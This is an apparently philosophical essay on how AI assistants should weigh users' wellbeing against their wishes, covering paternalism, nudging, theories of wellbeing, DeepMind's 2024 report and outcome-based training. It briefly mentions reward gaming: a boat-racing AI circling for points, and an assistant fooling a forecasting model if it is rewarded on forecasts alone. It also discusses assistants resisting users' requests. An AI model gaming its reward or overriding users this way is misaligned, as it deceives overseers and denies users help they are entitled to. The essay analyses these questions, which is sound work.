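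The first argument is a little weaker for an AI assistant, because the assistant may know more than the user about how often bakeries fail, and people often misjudge what will make them happy. But the advice also depends on how much the user would mind failing and how long they have wanted this, and the user knows more about both. This suggests that the assistant should supply and defend the odds, while the user supplies most of the values. Mill's argument about learning is stronger for an assistant than for a human adviser, because an assistant can discourage bakers in many towns rather than just one.

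Consent also matters, because interference that someone has agreed to isn't paternalistic. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose that companies offer an optional mode designed for users' long-term wellbeing. Users would choose whether the assistant acts as a concierge that does what they ask, a collaborator that thinks with them, or a coach that challenges them. The coach would have to give reasons for its objections, and the user could overrule it. This would let someone ask in advance for a hard conversation about the bakery. But the people who most need a coach may not choose one. In a survey of 148 undergraduates by some of the same researchers, relatively few said they would take a personal problem to a chatbot described as a coach.

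### Nudging

An assistant could influence the user without refusing or lying. It could say that 60% of such bakeries fail, or that 40% succeed. It could write a resignation letter and a letter asking for a pay rise, and put the pay rise letter first. These are nudges, ways of presenting a choice that influence what people choose without removing any options. A familiar example is an employer enrolling its staff in a pension plan unless they opt out.

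The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who helped popularise nudges, argues that they are unavoidable because somebody has to present every choice in some way. If he is right, the assistant may as well present the bakery in the way that is best for the user.

Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, disagrees. Many equivalent ways of presenting a choice lead to about the same results, and some framing effects shrink as people gain experience. He also distinguishes unplanned influence from designed influence. The streets of an old town affect where people walk, even if nobody planned them to. The assistant has to mention either success or failure first, but it doesn't have to choose the order for its effect on the user.

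Koralus is mainly concerned about scale. A nudge in one company's pension form affects that company's staff, but an assistant could shape millions of people's decisions about work, health and money. He calls the result "autocomplete for life". Even if each nudge helped, people would set their own priorities less and less. They would also make fewer independent attempts to find out what works, much as Mill feared.

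Koralus also cites a study that found no evidence that nudges work after correcting for publication bias. This supports his argument against relying on nudges, but it weakens his argument that they are dangerous, because ineffective nudges would do little harm. The danger from assistants would have to come from something they do better than pension forms, such as answering each objection as the user raises it.

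Koralus wants AI systems to question people as Socrates did and help them reach their own judgement, rather than nudge them. For example, the assistant could ask what would have to happen in the first six months for the user to close the bakery. Questions can also steer people, and a user who has asked for an opinion may find questions alone evasive. If the assistant openly states its opinion, with its reasons and both versions of the odds, the user has something to argue with, and Mill allowed this kind of influence.

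### How far people follow the advice

The difference between informing someone and deciding for them matters less if people do whatever an assistant suggests. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) tested whether they do, using a representative sample of 2,302 people in the UK. Most spent 20 minutes talking to GPT-4o about a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked to it about hobbies and interests. The researchers, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, contacted everyone again two to three weeks later.

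By then, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the model's advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group, who had also received some suggestions. Among people who talked about their careers, the share was 64.8%. Giving GPT-4o personal information about the participant raised the overall figure slightly, from 73.6% to 77.7%.

People didn't become noticeably more careful when more was at stake. More than 60% followed advice even when it was relatively consequential, time-consuming or hard to reverse. But most participants brought fairly minor problems, so the study provides little evidence about people deciding whether to resign. The results also rely on participants' own reports of what they did, and some may have exaggerated or already intended to do what GPT-4o suggested.

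The advice didn't improve their wellbeing compared with a chat about hobbies. Immediately afterwards, people who discussed a problem felt slightly worse than the control group, and by the follow-up there was no difference. Those who followed the advice improved more than those who didn't, but the same was true of people who followed suggestions about their hobbies. The people who followed through, in either group, may just have been more motivated in general. Since everyone talked to GPT-4o, the trial can't show whether its advice was better than none.

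The researchers combined questionnaires about mood, depression, anxiety and satisfaction into a single score. A hedonist would find that score useful but would want it measured again after a year. A desire theorist would ask whether the people who wanted a new job had found one, and two to three weeks is too soon to tell. The trial also provides little evidence about dangerous advice, because the researchers had a second model check every reply and replace any that seemed harmful. It flagged very few, and on review only 0.09% of the model's messages were potentially harmful.

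Other evidence suggests that people don't follow AI advice blindly. Akbulut and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which participants seldom adopted an AI's moral advice when it came with bad reasons. Giving reasons is therefore a useful safeguard, because users can notice when the reasons are weak.

AI advice also compares well with free advice online. In *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o and GPT-5 to answer 50 posts from a Reddit forum about self-discipline. They recruited 161 raters whose jobs involve giving advice, such as teachers, counsellors and human resources staff, and didn't tell them who had written each reply. The raters preferred both models' replies to the most popular human comments, and this preference was stronger when they ranked the replies by how much good they would do over several months.

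But they were only predicting those benefits, and nobody followed the advice to see what happened. The AI replies may also have looked more careful because they tended to be longer. On 25 of the posts, GPT-4o's replies averaged 191 words and the top human comments 113. In a second experiment, the replies that raters judged best overall were human comments that a language model had lightly edited. Some of the models' advantage may therefore come from how they present advice, which matters less to the would-be baker than whether the 40% is accurate.

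### When failure could kill

Now suppose the user wants to leave the accounts department to climb cliffs without ropes and sell films of the climbs. Each year they would have a 5% chance of a fall that kills them or causes lasting injury.

The assistant can start by pointing out that a 5% yearly risk means a chance of about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of at least one such fall over ten years. A user who had thought only about the coming year may change their mind. A cautious user who squared the probabilities, as in Buchak's rule, would give a safe decade a weight of only about 0.36. The ten-year scale from the bakery example is also too short here, because a thirty-year-old who dies loses perhaps fifty years of life.

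The assistant should also challenge the plan more firmly than it would a plan to open a bakery. It might suggest ropes, or filming less dangerous climbs, and ask who depends on the user. If the user says they don't much care whether they fall, they may be suicidal, and the assistant should respond to that before discussing careers and help them reach someone who can keep them safe. A soft paternalist can support this, because someone in that state may not be choosing freely.

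In a similar case, Mill thought it right to pull someone back from an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn them, because they don't want to fall into the river. But if the bridge is only risky, and the person is an adult in their right mind, he thought others should warn them and let them cross. An assistant in a conversation nearly always has time to warn its user, so Mill's exception would rarely justify doing more than that.

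A hard paternalist could answer that death is different because it ends the person's ability to choose. Even Mill opposed letting people sell themselves into slavery, because they would be using their freedom to give it up. But the climber is accepting a risk of death to live in a certain way. An argument that ruled this out would also count against ordinary mountaineering and deep-sea fishing.

All three theories can count an early death as a terrible loss, and none of them determines whether the assistant may use force or deception to prevent it. But they can affect how tempting force or deception looks. A hedonist who expects climbing to bring the user only slightly more pleasure than accounting will see very little benefit to justify the risk. A desire theorist may think that a user who has wanted to climb all their life has a great deal to gain.

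Later feedback can't correct the assistant's advice to climbers as it might its advice to the baker. If a developer asked climbers after five years whether they were glad of the assistant's encouragement, only the survivors could answer, and they might well be delighted.

Declining to help could be reasonable for some tasks and harmful for others. If the assistant refuses to plan a route for a ropeless climb, the user may still climb, but the assistant hasn't made the climb easier. If it also refuses to discuss the weather, loose rock or how to practise on a rope, it withholds information that could keep the user alive. It could openly decline to plan the route and help with the rest.

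## How Google DeepMind's 2024 report used the three theories

An assistant that plans the climber's route does what the climber wants, while one that refuses puts the climber's safety first. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, listed the things an AI system could serve when a person's wishes and interests differ like this. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) applied his ideas to assistants. The report has 57 authors and 20 chapters, one of them about wellbeing.

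### Gabriel's six targets

To see how the targets on Gabriel's list differ, suppose the novelist stops asking for advice and types "send my book to agents".

| Target | What the assistant does | What happens to the novel |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | what the user literally tells it to do | it goes to every agent the assistant can find, including estate agents |
| Expressed intentions | what the user means | it goes to literary agents who handle that kind of book |
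| Revealed preferences | what the user's behaviour shows they prefer | the assistant praises it first, if the novelist has always rated praise highly |
| Informed preferences | what the user would want if rational and informed | the assistant may suggest revising it |
| Interest or wellbeing | what is objectively best for the user | the assistant gives whatever help would do the novelist most good |
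| Values | what it morally ought to do, as the user or society defines this | the assistant also considers other people, such as the agents |

Gabriel quickly rejects the idea that AI should follow instructions literally, because the result may not be what the person wanted. King Midas got exactly what he asked for, and an AI system trained to score points in a boat-racing game went in circles collecting them and never finished the race. Doing what the user means is better, but people sometimes mean to do something foolish or harmful.

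Behaviour is a poor guide partly because many different sets of preferences fit the same choices. If the novelist deletes a chapter, they may have disliked it or just wanted a shorter book. Behaviour also provides little evidence about what people want in emergencies, because they rarely face them. Using informed preferences would remove some mistakes, but the developer would then need a standard for correcting the preferences users show. A well-informed person who reasons perfectly about how to get what they want can still want to hurt themselves.

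Gabriel sees much merit in serving interests instead. He mentions hedonism and desire theory in one sentence, then says the most widespread accounts of wellbeing include several goods, such as health, shelter, education, autonomy, relationships and self-worth. An assistant that served these wouldn't help its user do something self-destructive, and would be less likely to harm other people when it acted for a group. He also thinks people disagree about wellbeing only within fairly narrow limits.

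That is true of much of his list. A hedonist agrees that people need shelter, because being cold and wet is miserable. But shelter is good mainly for what it leads to, and people who agree that it is good can disagree about why. They can also agree that friendship is usually good for people and still disagree about whether more of it would be good for the contented sixty-year-old who doesn't want it.

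Gabriel's objections to serving interests are about morality in general. Stealing may be in someone's interest, but that doesn't entitle them to steal. Punishing an innocent scapegoat might be in a society's interest and still be wrong. A theory of interests also doesn't establish how to weigh one person against another, whether to count animals and future people, or whether nature matters for its own sake. He therefore prefers to align AI with values, which can combine a user's instructions with limits on them. These objections matter little when an assistant advises one person about their own novel.

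A desire theorist would also draw up the list differently. On an informed-desire theory, what is good for the novelist is what they would want if they were informed, so informed preferences and wellbeing are a single target. A developer who chose informed preferences would have adopted a desire theory of wellbeing, perhaps without realizing it, unless they chose that target only out of respect for users' autonomy.

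### Helpful, honest and harmless

Amanda Askell and colleagues at Anthropic proposed in 2021 that an assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless. In chapter 5 of the 2024 report, Gabriel and Geoff Keeling accept that this influential standard has worked well in practice, but they think it is incomplete.

Askell's group had also given a deeper explanation of why these qualities matter, based on human interests. An assistant should promote people's interests and avoid damaging them, and honesty is useful because it helps the assistant do both. Gabriel and Keeling object that this explanation doesn't define "interest". On many promising theories of wellbeing, people need several things, such as health, education and happiness, and these can conflict. For example, a person might want something that is bad for their long-term health. The framework treats such conflicts as superficial, as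 though the assistant could always act on the user's overall balance of interests.

Whether this is a mistake depends on which theory of wellbeing is true. A hedonist can put a smoker's enjoyment tonight and illness in thirty years on a single scale, and a desire theorist can try to do the same using the strength of the smoker's desires. An objective-list theorist still has to decide how to weigh health against pleasure, even if the assistant can predict every consequence of smoking. Gabriel and Keeling's objection is therefore strongest if some objective-list theory is true.

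The missing definition matters for honesty too. Askell's group wrote that an aligned system would serve people's interest in not being misled. If that interest is basic, the comforting lie harms the eighty-five-year-old even if they never find out, as it does on Parfit's list. If people have it only because lies usually lead to other harms, this lie may do no harm. Gabriel and Keeling suggest that truth may matter in its own right but don't pursue the idea.

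### One paragraph for each theory

Chapter 6, on wellbeing, has eight authors, including the AI researcher Nenad Tomašev, who is listed first, and Gabriel, Keeling and Arianna Manzini. Its short section on philosophy has a paragraph on each theory, following the division that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as standard.

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* reports three criticisms of hedonism. The theory leaves out other goods, such as meaningful accomplishment. It counts all pleasures as equally significant, including evil ones. And it isn't obvious how to measure feelings in a way that allows comparisons between people. The report names Mill among the hedonists but doesn't mention his view that some pleasures are higher than others.

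They then defend hedonism, arguing that such objections at best show it is a poor guide to practical decisions in economics and public policy, and have less bearing on whether it is true. This is a good reply to the objection about measurement, since hedonism could be true even if pleasure is hard to measure. But the chapter is for developers, who need a guide to practical decisions.

The measurement problem matters more to them for some decisions than for others. An assistant choosing between two replies to the novelist only has to compare how the novelist would feel after each. A developer choosing between two versions of the assistant has to compare different people's feelings. Suppose a new version makes 600,000 users slightly happier and 400,000 others more miserable. To know whether it is an improvement, the developer has to weigh the first group's slight gains against the second group's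 added misery.

Later in the chapter, Gabriel and colleagues describe Kahneman and Krueger's index of unpleasant time, which avoids some of this difficulty, but they don't point this out.

The report's paragraph on desire theory distinguishes immediate wishes from preferences about one's life overall, and revealed preferences from informed, or "ideal", ones. Gabriel and colleagues conclude that, on this theory, what makes a person's life go well is ultimately up to them. That conclusion fits actual desires better than ideal ones, because people can be wrong about what they would want if they knew more.

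*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* raises the objection that people sometimes benefit from surprises. A user who has never heard any jazz can't have wanted to hear it, but might love it. This is a problem for a theory of actual desires, but an informed-desire theorist can answer that the user would have wanted to hear jazz if they had known what it was like.

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* raises three questions about objective lists: what belongs on the list, who should decide, and whether it is permissible to disregard someone's preferences because they don't match it. The third question is about paternalism, and an objective list doesn't settle it.

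The chapter then discusses psychology, including self-determination theory, according to which people need autonomy, competence and close connections with others to feel well. These needs resemble items on an objective list, but a hedonist can accept the psychologists' findings too, because they concern what causes people to feel well.

### Not harming users

Gabriel and colleagues say at the start of chapter 6 that assistants should not harm their users' wellbeing, but take no position on whether assistants should aim to raise it above a baseline. This commitment is modest enough for anyone to accept, but a developer needs to know what counts as harm to act on it, and the theories disagree about that. A hedonist thinks the undiscovered lie benefits the eighty-five-year-old, while an objective-list theorist can think it harms them.

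The developer also needs to know what to compare the user's life with. In the made-up example, unlimited warmth left the lonely user better off than before they had an assistant, but worse off than if the assistant had successfully encouraged them to see their friends. It therefore harms this user compared with having the best available assistant, but not compared with having no assistant. Gabriel and colleagues mention a baseline but don't say which comparison they mean.

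### Spurious objectives

In a passage about user preferences, Gabriel and colleagues return briefly to the theories and write that assistants built on desire satisfaction may be "more easily directed towards spurious objectives" than those built on an objective list. This is the chapter's only direct comparison of how assistants based on different theories would behave, and Gabriel and colleagues give no argument or example to support it.

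One argument is that an assistant can change what its user wants and then satisfy the new desire, as it did for the novelist who came to want daily chapters, but it can't change whether achievement is on the objective list. Just afterwards, Gabriel and colleagues warn of a related danger, that if users adapt to an assistant, it becomes hard to tell whether their lives have improved or they have only adjusted.

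The report cites a 2008 experiment in which Smith and Kantor compared a search system with versions they had deliberately made worse. People using the worse versions found what they were looking for just as often, because they changed how they searched. A developer who looked only at the success rate would not have noticed that these versions were worse.

The objective list's advantage is smaller in practice, because an assistant can't directly observe friendship or achievement. A developer who wanted an assistant to promote friendship would have to measure something else, such as how many messages users exchanged with other people. The assistant could increase that number by prompting users to send birthday greetings to people they hardly know.

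Informed desires may also be harder to manipulate than the sentence suggests, if they depend on what users would have wanted had they foreseen the change. The danger of manipulation is greatest for actual desires. Gabriel and colleagues similarly warn that an assistant with access only to revealed preferences, not ideal ones, may satisfy its user's immediate wishes while harming their long-term wellbeing. They consider this particularly likely when a company makes money from short-term gratification.

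"The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants" calls the balance between short-term wishes and long-term wellbeing one of the most important open questions in assistant design. But the three theories would still disagree about someone like the contented sixty-year-old, even if an assistant looked further ahead.

### Choosing a measure

A developer also needs a theory to choose a measure of wellbeing. Gabriel and colleagues explain that developers have to use proxies because wellbeing can't be observed directly, and that a good proxy relates closely to wellbeing. They list 19 existing indices, including the United Nations' Human Development Index and Gross National Happiness.

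One of the report's examples shows how much the choice of theory matters. Health might seem a strong proxy for wellbeing towards the end of life, but in a 2017 study illness accounted for only 20% of the variation in self-reported wellbeing. This counts against using health as a proxy if wellbeing is happiness or satisfaction, and if people report these accurately. If health is on the objective list, as it is for Reichlin, illness makes a person's life go worse even when they report that they are doing well. The weak correlation would then suggest that self-reports miss part of wellbeing.

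### The six recommendations

Chapter 6 ends with six recommendations for developers. The table shows how far each one depends on a theory of wellbeing.

| Recommendation | What developers should do | Whether they need a theory |
|---|---|---|
| Involve experts and communities | work with psychologists, health and social scientists, and people from different groups | not to start with |
| Adopt a clear and context-dependent understanding of wellbeing | state the idea of wellbeing behind the design, and allow for differences between cultures and groups | yes, though the chapter leaves open which one |
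| Use appropriate proxies | choose measures that research supports, and not assume that productivity improves lives | yes, to judge which proxies are appropriate |
| Understand the complexity of preferences | distinguish short-term from long-term preferences, and revealed from ideal ones | partly, since every theorist can use preferences as evidence |
| Collect data effectively and ethically | gather subjective and objective data while respecting privacy | yes for choosing the data, no for protecting privacy |
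| Monitor | track explicit metrics after release | yes, to choose the metrics |

A developer who refused to adopt any theory of wellbeing could consult experts and protect users' privacy, but would have difficulty following most of the chapter's other recommendations. One of these is to adopt a clear understanding of wellbeing, which requires choosing a theory, and the chapter gives no method for choosing.

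The same recommendation warns developers not to impose a "universalist conception" of wellbeing. This could mean they should allow for local differences when they design assistants and measure results. Every theorist can accept that, because people in Lagos and Oslo may enjoy and want different things and make friends in different ways. But it could also mean that different things are good in themselves for people in different cultures. Hedonists would reject this, as would anyone who thinks a single objective list applies to everyone.

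### Whether chapter 11 fills the gap

Chapters 5 and 6 don't work through any case where the theories lead to opposite advice. They also don't discuss hybrid theories or objections to idealised desires, such as Sobel's argument that nobody could know every possible life from the inside. They offer no method for choosing among the theories, or for deciding what a developer should do when unsure which is right.

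Chapter 11, on relationships between users and assistants, comes closer. Gabriel and colleagues use the same four values there as in Manzini and colleagues' separate paper: benefit, flourishing, autonomy and care. Gabriel and colleagues claim that deep relationships are good for people in themselves as well as useful, because human life would be less meaningful without them. A hedonist would deny that such relationships are good in themselves, and so would a desire theorist, at least for someone who wouldn't want them even when fully informed. The chapter doesn't mention this disagreement.

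The report also describes what is very nearly a conflict between the theories. A user of Replika, an app that provides AI companions, likes that their companion comes without family, children or friends to deal with. "I'm in control, and I can do what I want," the user says. The user enjoys the relationship and wants it, so a hedonist and a desire theorist both have reasons to approve. Gabriel and colleagues worry that people in such relationships will miss opportunities to grow.

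"The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants" treats this mainly as a conflict between short-term and long-term benefit. But even if the user kept enjoying and wanting the companion for the rest of their life, someone who counts personal growth as a good in itself could still think the user had lost something.

Gabriel and colleagues also say that they don't expect every user to want self-improvement, and that assistants should support personal growth for those who do. A hybrid theorist could agree, reasoning that growth benefits people only if they enjoy or endorse it. A list theorist could also agree, reasoning that growth is good for everyone but nobody should force it on people. If a user has never thought about self-improvement, the list theorist has a reason to mention opportunities for growth straight away, while the hybrid theorist would first want to know whether the user might come to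 value them.

Philosophers are partly to blame for these gaps. In Daily Nous' *Philosophy of Well-Being*, a critic of the field complains that theories of wellbeing are far too abstract and that philosophers don't think it is their job to make them measurable for practitioners. A developer can easily look up hedonism but is unlikely to find a philosophy handbook that explains what a hedonistic assistant would say to a novelist.

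Gabriel and colleagues might also have thought that conflicts between the theories were too rare to need much attention. *Positive Alignment* (2026), a later paper that shares some authors with the report, suggests that the goods the theories identify tend to reinforce one another. That would be a fair reason to keep the discussion short, but it doesn't help with users for whom the goods conflict.

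### The defence from pluralism

A better defence is that a company shouldn't choose a theory of wellbeing for everyone. Gabriel argued for this in 2020, drawing on Rawls. Reasonable people disagree about how to live, and even someone who had discovered the true moral theory couldn't expect to persuade everyone else with evidence and argument. A company that built that theory into a powerful technology would impose its values on people who reasonably reject them. Gabriel therefore looks for principles that people with different beliefs could accept as fair.

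One way to find them is to look for principles that people already share, even if they hold them for different reasons. Gabriel's main example is human rights. A Catholic and a hedonist might similarly agree that assistants shouldn't make people emotionally dependent. But people can agree on a word while disagreeing about what it means. Gabriel cites a 2019 review of 84 documents on AI ethics, which found that they converged on five principles, including fairness and privacy, but that people interpreted those principles in substantially different ways. People could easily agree that assistants should support wellbeing, too, and still disagree about what wellbeing is.

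Another way is to ask what people would choose behind Rawls's veil of ignorance, without knowing their own beliefs or their place in society. Gabriel thinks they would want AI to be safe and, more tentatively, to remain under some human control. They might also choose a flexible assistant. Someone who could turn out to be either the lonely user or the contented sixty-year-old has reason to reject both an assistant that pressed everyone to make friends and one that never mentioned friends.

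The remaining option is to combine people's actual views, for example by voting. Gabriel points out that this has well-known difficulties, and the lonely user's case can illustrate one. Suppose three equal groups vote on how warm an assistant should be:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | unlimited warmth | encouragement | limits |
| B | encouragement | limits | unlimited warmth |
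| C | limits | unlimited warmth | encouragement |

Group C wants time limits, but would rather have no limits than an assistant that keeps asking about their friends. Two thirds of the voters prefer unlimited warmth to encouragement, two thirds prefer encouragement to limits, and two thirds prefer limits to unlimited warmth. Whichever policy the developer picks, a majority would rather have one of the others. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved more generally that any rule for combining people's rankings must violate at least one of a few very mild conditions. Voting can still be a fair way to decide, but a different and equally reasonable procedure might have led to a different decision.

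In Chapter 5 of the 2024 report, Gabriel and Keeling also propose that an assistant is aligned with an individual user if it benefits them when they ask it to and in the way they expect. This rule settles some cases without a theory of wellbeing. The eighty-five-year-old asked for the assistant's opinion and expected a sincere one, so the lie breaks the rule even if it would have made them happier. The contented sixty-year-old didn't ask for help with their social life, so an assistant that kept bringing up dinner with the neighbours would also break it.

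The rule doesn't determine whether an assistant should flatter a user who asks for flattery and expects to get it. That depends on whether flattery would benefit the user, and the answer differs between the theories.

Pluralism is a good reason for a developer to let users make choices they understand and can reverse, such as how blunt the assistant should be about their writing. It is also a good reason for Gabriel and colleagues not to endorse a theory, but it doesn't justify leaving out what the theories imply. If the public is going to help choose the principles, people need to know how the options differ. The report could have described how an assistant based on each theory would answer the same user, without recommending a theory.

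### Where developers still need a default

An assistant needs some default behavior before its user has chosen anything. Gabriel and colleagues acknowledge in chapter 6 that some users don't have strong preferences and others can't express theirs accurately. Asking these users to choose an idea of wellbeing may not produce a useful answer.

Developers also make choices during training that users never see. For example, they decide whether to collect ratings straight after a conversation or months later, and either choice favours some of the theories over others. In chapter 5, Gabriel and Keeling observe that the principles developers use in training often rest on private decisions, and that the people who rate replies may be quite unlike the people who receive them. They hope that more participatory methods will improve this, but developers are releasing assistants in the meantime.

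If a developer puts off deciding what counts as wellbeing, the assistant will by default learn from whatever feedback is easiest to collect, usually users' immediate approval. None of the three theories equates that approval with what is good for a person.

In many cases, the developer can choose a default that all three theories support. An assistant that gives the novelist a frank opinion kindly, asks what they hope will happen and leaves the decision to them is fairly easy to defend under any of the three. The developer could publish this default and let users change it. The contented sixty-year-old is a harder case, because they have already thought about making more friends and said no. The assistant can raise the subject again next year or drop it for good, and the developer has to decide which it will do for users who haven't stated a preference.

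## How other philosophers and the companies' own rules define the user's good

In *So, Tell Me What Users Want, What They Really, Really Want!* (2018), Lyngs, Binns and two other computer scientists at Oxford name hedonism, desire satisfaction and objective lists as the usual philosophical answers to what makes a life go well. They then imagine a meeting at Gamaface, a company whose software suggests to three billion people, day and night, what they should do next. The chief executive wants the software to optimise a single metric for everyone, and three of the staff disagree about what it should be.

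### Three designers and their metrics

Randy, who designs the company's information systems, wants to give people more of whatever they keep choosing. He would also occasionally ask them to rate, from 1 to 10, how much they are doing what they most want to do, so as to catch addictions. Harald, who studies users, would have people look back on their activities and rate how well each matched what their ideal self would do. The software would then try to minimise their regret.

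Nichola, the company's ethicist, thinks it is unfair to make each person work out the good life alone. One of her metrics is based on the choices and regrets of similar users who have lived longer. The other is based on a philosophy or religion that the user picks, and also on reducing things that make nearly everyone miserable, such as loneliness.

The metrics can disagree about the user who gave up writing and now reads a new chapter from an assistant every day.

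| Metric | Closest theory | When the daily chapters score well |
|---|---|---|
| Randy's: what people choose and say they want at the time | actual desires | the user reads every chapter and would rather do nothing else |
| Harald's: little regret on looking back | informed desires | the user's ideal self no longer writes |
| Nichola's: the experience of similar, older users | desires, with other people's lives as evidence | older people who stopped writing seldom regret it |
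| Nichola's: fit with a chosen philosophy | objective list, though the user picks the list | the philosophy puts little value on achievement |

Nichola also criticises Harald's metric. People may regret a choice only because the alternative looks better from a distance, or feel no regret because they never appreciated what they missed. The second problem could easily affect the user with the daily chapters.

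Nobody at the meeting speaks for hedonism. Nichola mentions research on what makes people happy, but none of the metrics tracks users' moods.

The staff break for lunch without choosing a metric. Lyngs and colleagues conclude that every metric rests on assumptions about the good life, and that few arguments decisively favour any one of them. They still consider counting clicks or time spent clearly worse than the alternatives. They propose letting users choose between versions of the software built on Randy's, Harald's and Nichola's ideas.

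This favours Randy more than it seems to. If a user picks Randy's version on a lazy afternoon, their desire at that moment determines which idea of their good the software will follow for years. An objective list theorist could accept this out of respect for autonomy and still think the user had chosen badly.

Letting designers decide what is good for users is also risky, because they may mistake their own intentions for the users'. In the 1960s Warren Teitelman wrote software that corrected users' mistakes by guessing what they had meant, and critics complained that it guessed what Teitelman would have meant.

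### Whether the goods reinforce one another

A company would have less need to choose between the theories if they supported each other, as *Positive Alignment* argues they do. Researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities published the paper in May 2026. They want developers to help people flourish as well as prevent harm, just as doctors promote health as well as prevent disease. They would rather combine hedonic, desire, objective list and perfectionist theories than choose one, because they think virtues help people achieve meaningful goals, which brings them satisfaction and happiness. They call this a "virtuous cycle".

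Each step is a causal claim that is often true. A patient novelist is more likely to finish a good book, which may satisfy an old ambition and make them happy. But any step can fail. The patient novelist may have no talent. Plant's struggling artist judges painting to be the best life for them but is miserable. The contented sixty-year-old is happy without many friends.

A hedonist could also accept every step and still value virtue and achievement only as ways of becoming happy.

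Averages can hide conflicts between friendship and happiness. Suppose an assistant persuades 100 users to join a local club, and all of them make friends. Eighty become happier, but twenty find the evenings exhausting and become less happy. Friendship and happiness both rise across the group, so a developer looking at the averages would see them reinforcing each other. An assistant talking to one of the twenty would still have to decide whether to encourage them to keep attending.

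Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers accept much of this. They write that the dimensions of flourishing "do not reliably align with one another", and that the trade-offs vary between cultures, social positions and stages of life. They add that a flourishing life may include struggle and even suffering. This is more plausible than the cycle alone, but an assistant then needs some way to handle conflicts between the dimensions.

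The researchers mostly let users and their communities define the user's good. One person might want a system that just follows instructions, while another might ask for one that supports their long-term development. The researchers contrast such guidance, which a person has agreed to, with goals that experts impose.

That answers the question of who chooses, but one person's choices can also conflict. Suppose the novelist asks an assistant in January to help them become a better writer, and in March, after a bad day at work, asks it to write the next chapter. The researchers suggest that an assistant with memory could put "long-term projects and reflective values over impulsive requests". An informed-desire theorist would probably approve. But the researchers leave open when an assistant may resist its user's request, and what it should do if the two disagree about the user's long-term good.

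They do propose a measure that would help in March. Under it, an assistant succeeds if it helps the user finish the task and also builds the user's skills to do it alone later. Perfectionists and list theorists who value achievement would welcome this. A hedonist would ask whether the skill would bring the novelist more pleasure. For a task like renewing car insurance, most users don't need the skill.

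### Training on what happens later

Anderson and colleagues would keep ordinary preference training for most purposes, but would train their optional wellbeing mode on outcomes days or weeks after a conversation, such as less regret, steady progress towards goals, better relationships and more accurate beliefs.

In one of their examples, a user keeps asking for reassurance about someone they like, and the assistant replies each time that the other person is probably just busy. Each reply is comforting and may well be true, so a rater has no reason to mark it down. But after several weeks, the replies may have kept the user from seeing that the other person isn't interested.

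Training on later outcomes is difficult because the feedback arrives long after the replies. The novelist might exchange forty messages with an assistant and give a single regret score two months later. A bad score could be due to any of those messages or to something unrelated, such as a literary agent's bad mood. Computer scientists call this the credit-assignment problem.

Late feedback is also noisy and sparse. Suppose a developer wants to compare frank replies with comforting ones. The standard formula for the number of users needed in each group is roughly:

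n = 15.7 × (σ / δ)²

Here σ is the standard deviation of users' scores, and δ is the real difference between the groups. This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. As a made-up example, suppose frankness lowers immediate ratings by 1 point out of 10 and lowers regret two months later by 0.2 points, with a standard deviation of 2 in both cases. The developer needs 63 users per group to detect the effect on ratings and about 1,570 for the effect on regret. If only one user in ten answers the later survey, the developer has to ask about 15,700 people per group.

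Anderson and colleagues describe three ways to get a usable signal:

- **Score each reply for signs of good advice.** A reply might help the user live with uncertainty, invite them to see another person's point of view, or sympathise without agreeing. This is cheap, but researchers would first have to check that these signs predict better outcomes.
- **Forecast the outcome.** A second model predicts the eventual outcome from the conversation so far, and the assistant earns a reward whenever the forecast improves.
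- **Compare whole conversations.** The developer rewards conversations that ended in less regret, without working out which reply deserves the credit. This is the most expensive, since it depends on people reporting how things turned out.

Forecasts can provide more frequent feedback without changing which behaviour earns the most. Suppose a model predicts how clearly the novelist will understand their options in two months, on a scale from 0 to 10. The forecast starts at 5, falls to 4 after a frank comment on the draft, and rises to 6 once they have worked through a scene together. Two months later the novelist reports an 8. The assistant's rewards are −1, +2 and then another +2 when the real score beats the last forecast, so they add up to:

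−1 + 2 + 2 = 8 − 5 = 3

The total is always the real score minus the opening forecast. The assistant can't affect the opening forecast, so it can raise its total only by improving the real score. If the developer stopped collecting real scores and rewarded the forecast alone, the assistant could get more reward by writing whatever made the forecasting model predict a higher score.

As Anderson and colleagues point out, this technique doesn't determine which outcome to reward. They say their proposal doesn't require a particular theory of wellbeing, but the outcomes they mention fit some theories better than others.

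| Outcome or questionnaire | Theory it fits best |
|---|---|
| Less regret | informed desires, with the user's later self as judge |
| Progress towards goals | actual desires, especially about one's life as a whole |
| More accurate beliefs | an objective list that includes knowledge |
| Satisfaction with Life Scale | desires about one's life as a whole |
| PERMA Profiler, which covers positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment | an objective list that includes pleasure |

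Hedonism fits least well, because Anderson and colleagues contrast wellbeing with how people feel at the moment. Their examples are a woman in labour who is in pain but very happy, and an athlete who is proud of a gruelling workout. A hedonist can explain both by counting the happiness and pride as well as the pain. The examples are a problem for hedonists who consider only physical sensations, or only the next few minutes, but few hedonists do.

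Rewarding several outcomes doesn't remove the conflicts between them. Suppose the accounts worker who dreamed of a bakery stays in their job. They make no progress towards their goal, but an assistant could keep their regret low by often reminding them how many bakeries fail. Rewarding low regret in training would encourage the assistant to console people about whatever they had chosen, while rewarding progress might encourage it to push people to leave their jobs.

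Anderson and colleagues suggest weighting each outcome according to the context and the role the user has picked for the assistant. Someone still has to set the weights, and a developer who counts regret twice as heavily as progress has taken a position on what is good for the accounts worker.

They admit that even an optional mode can steer people through its defaults and labels, and they want these audited. Because follow-up surveys could intrude on users' privacy, they propose collecting as little information as possible, and only from people who agree.

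### Norms for the role of an assistant

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that an assistant should follow the norms that suit its role rather than treat preferences as the target, much as a self-driving car should follow the rules of the road. They consider informed preferences only a partial solution, since these can change too.

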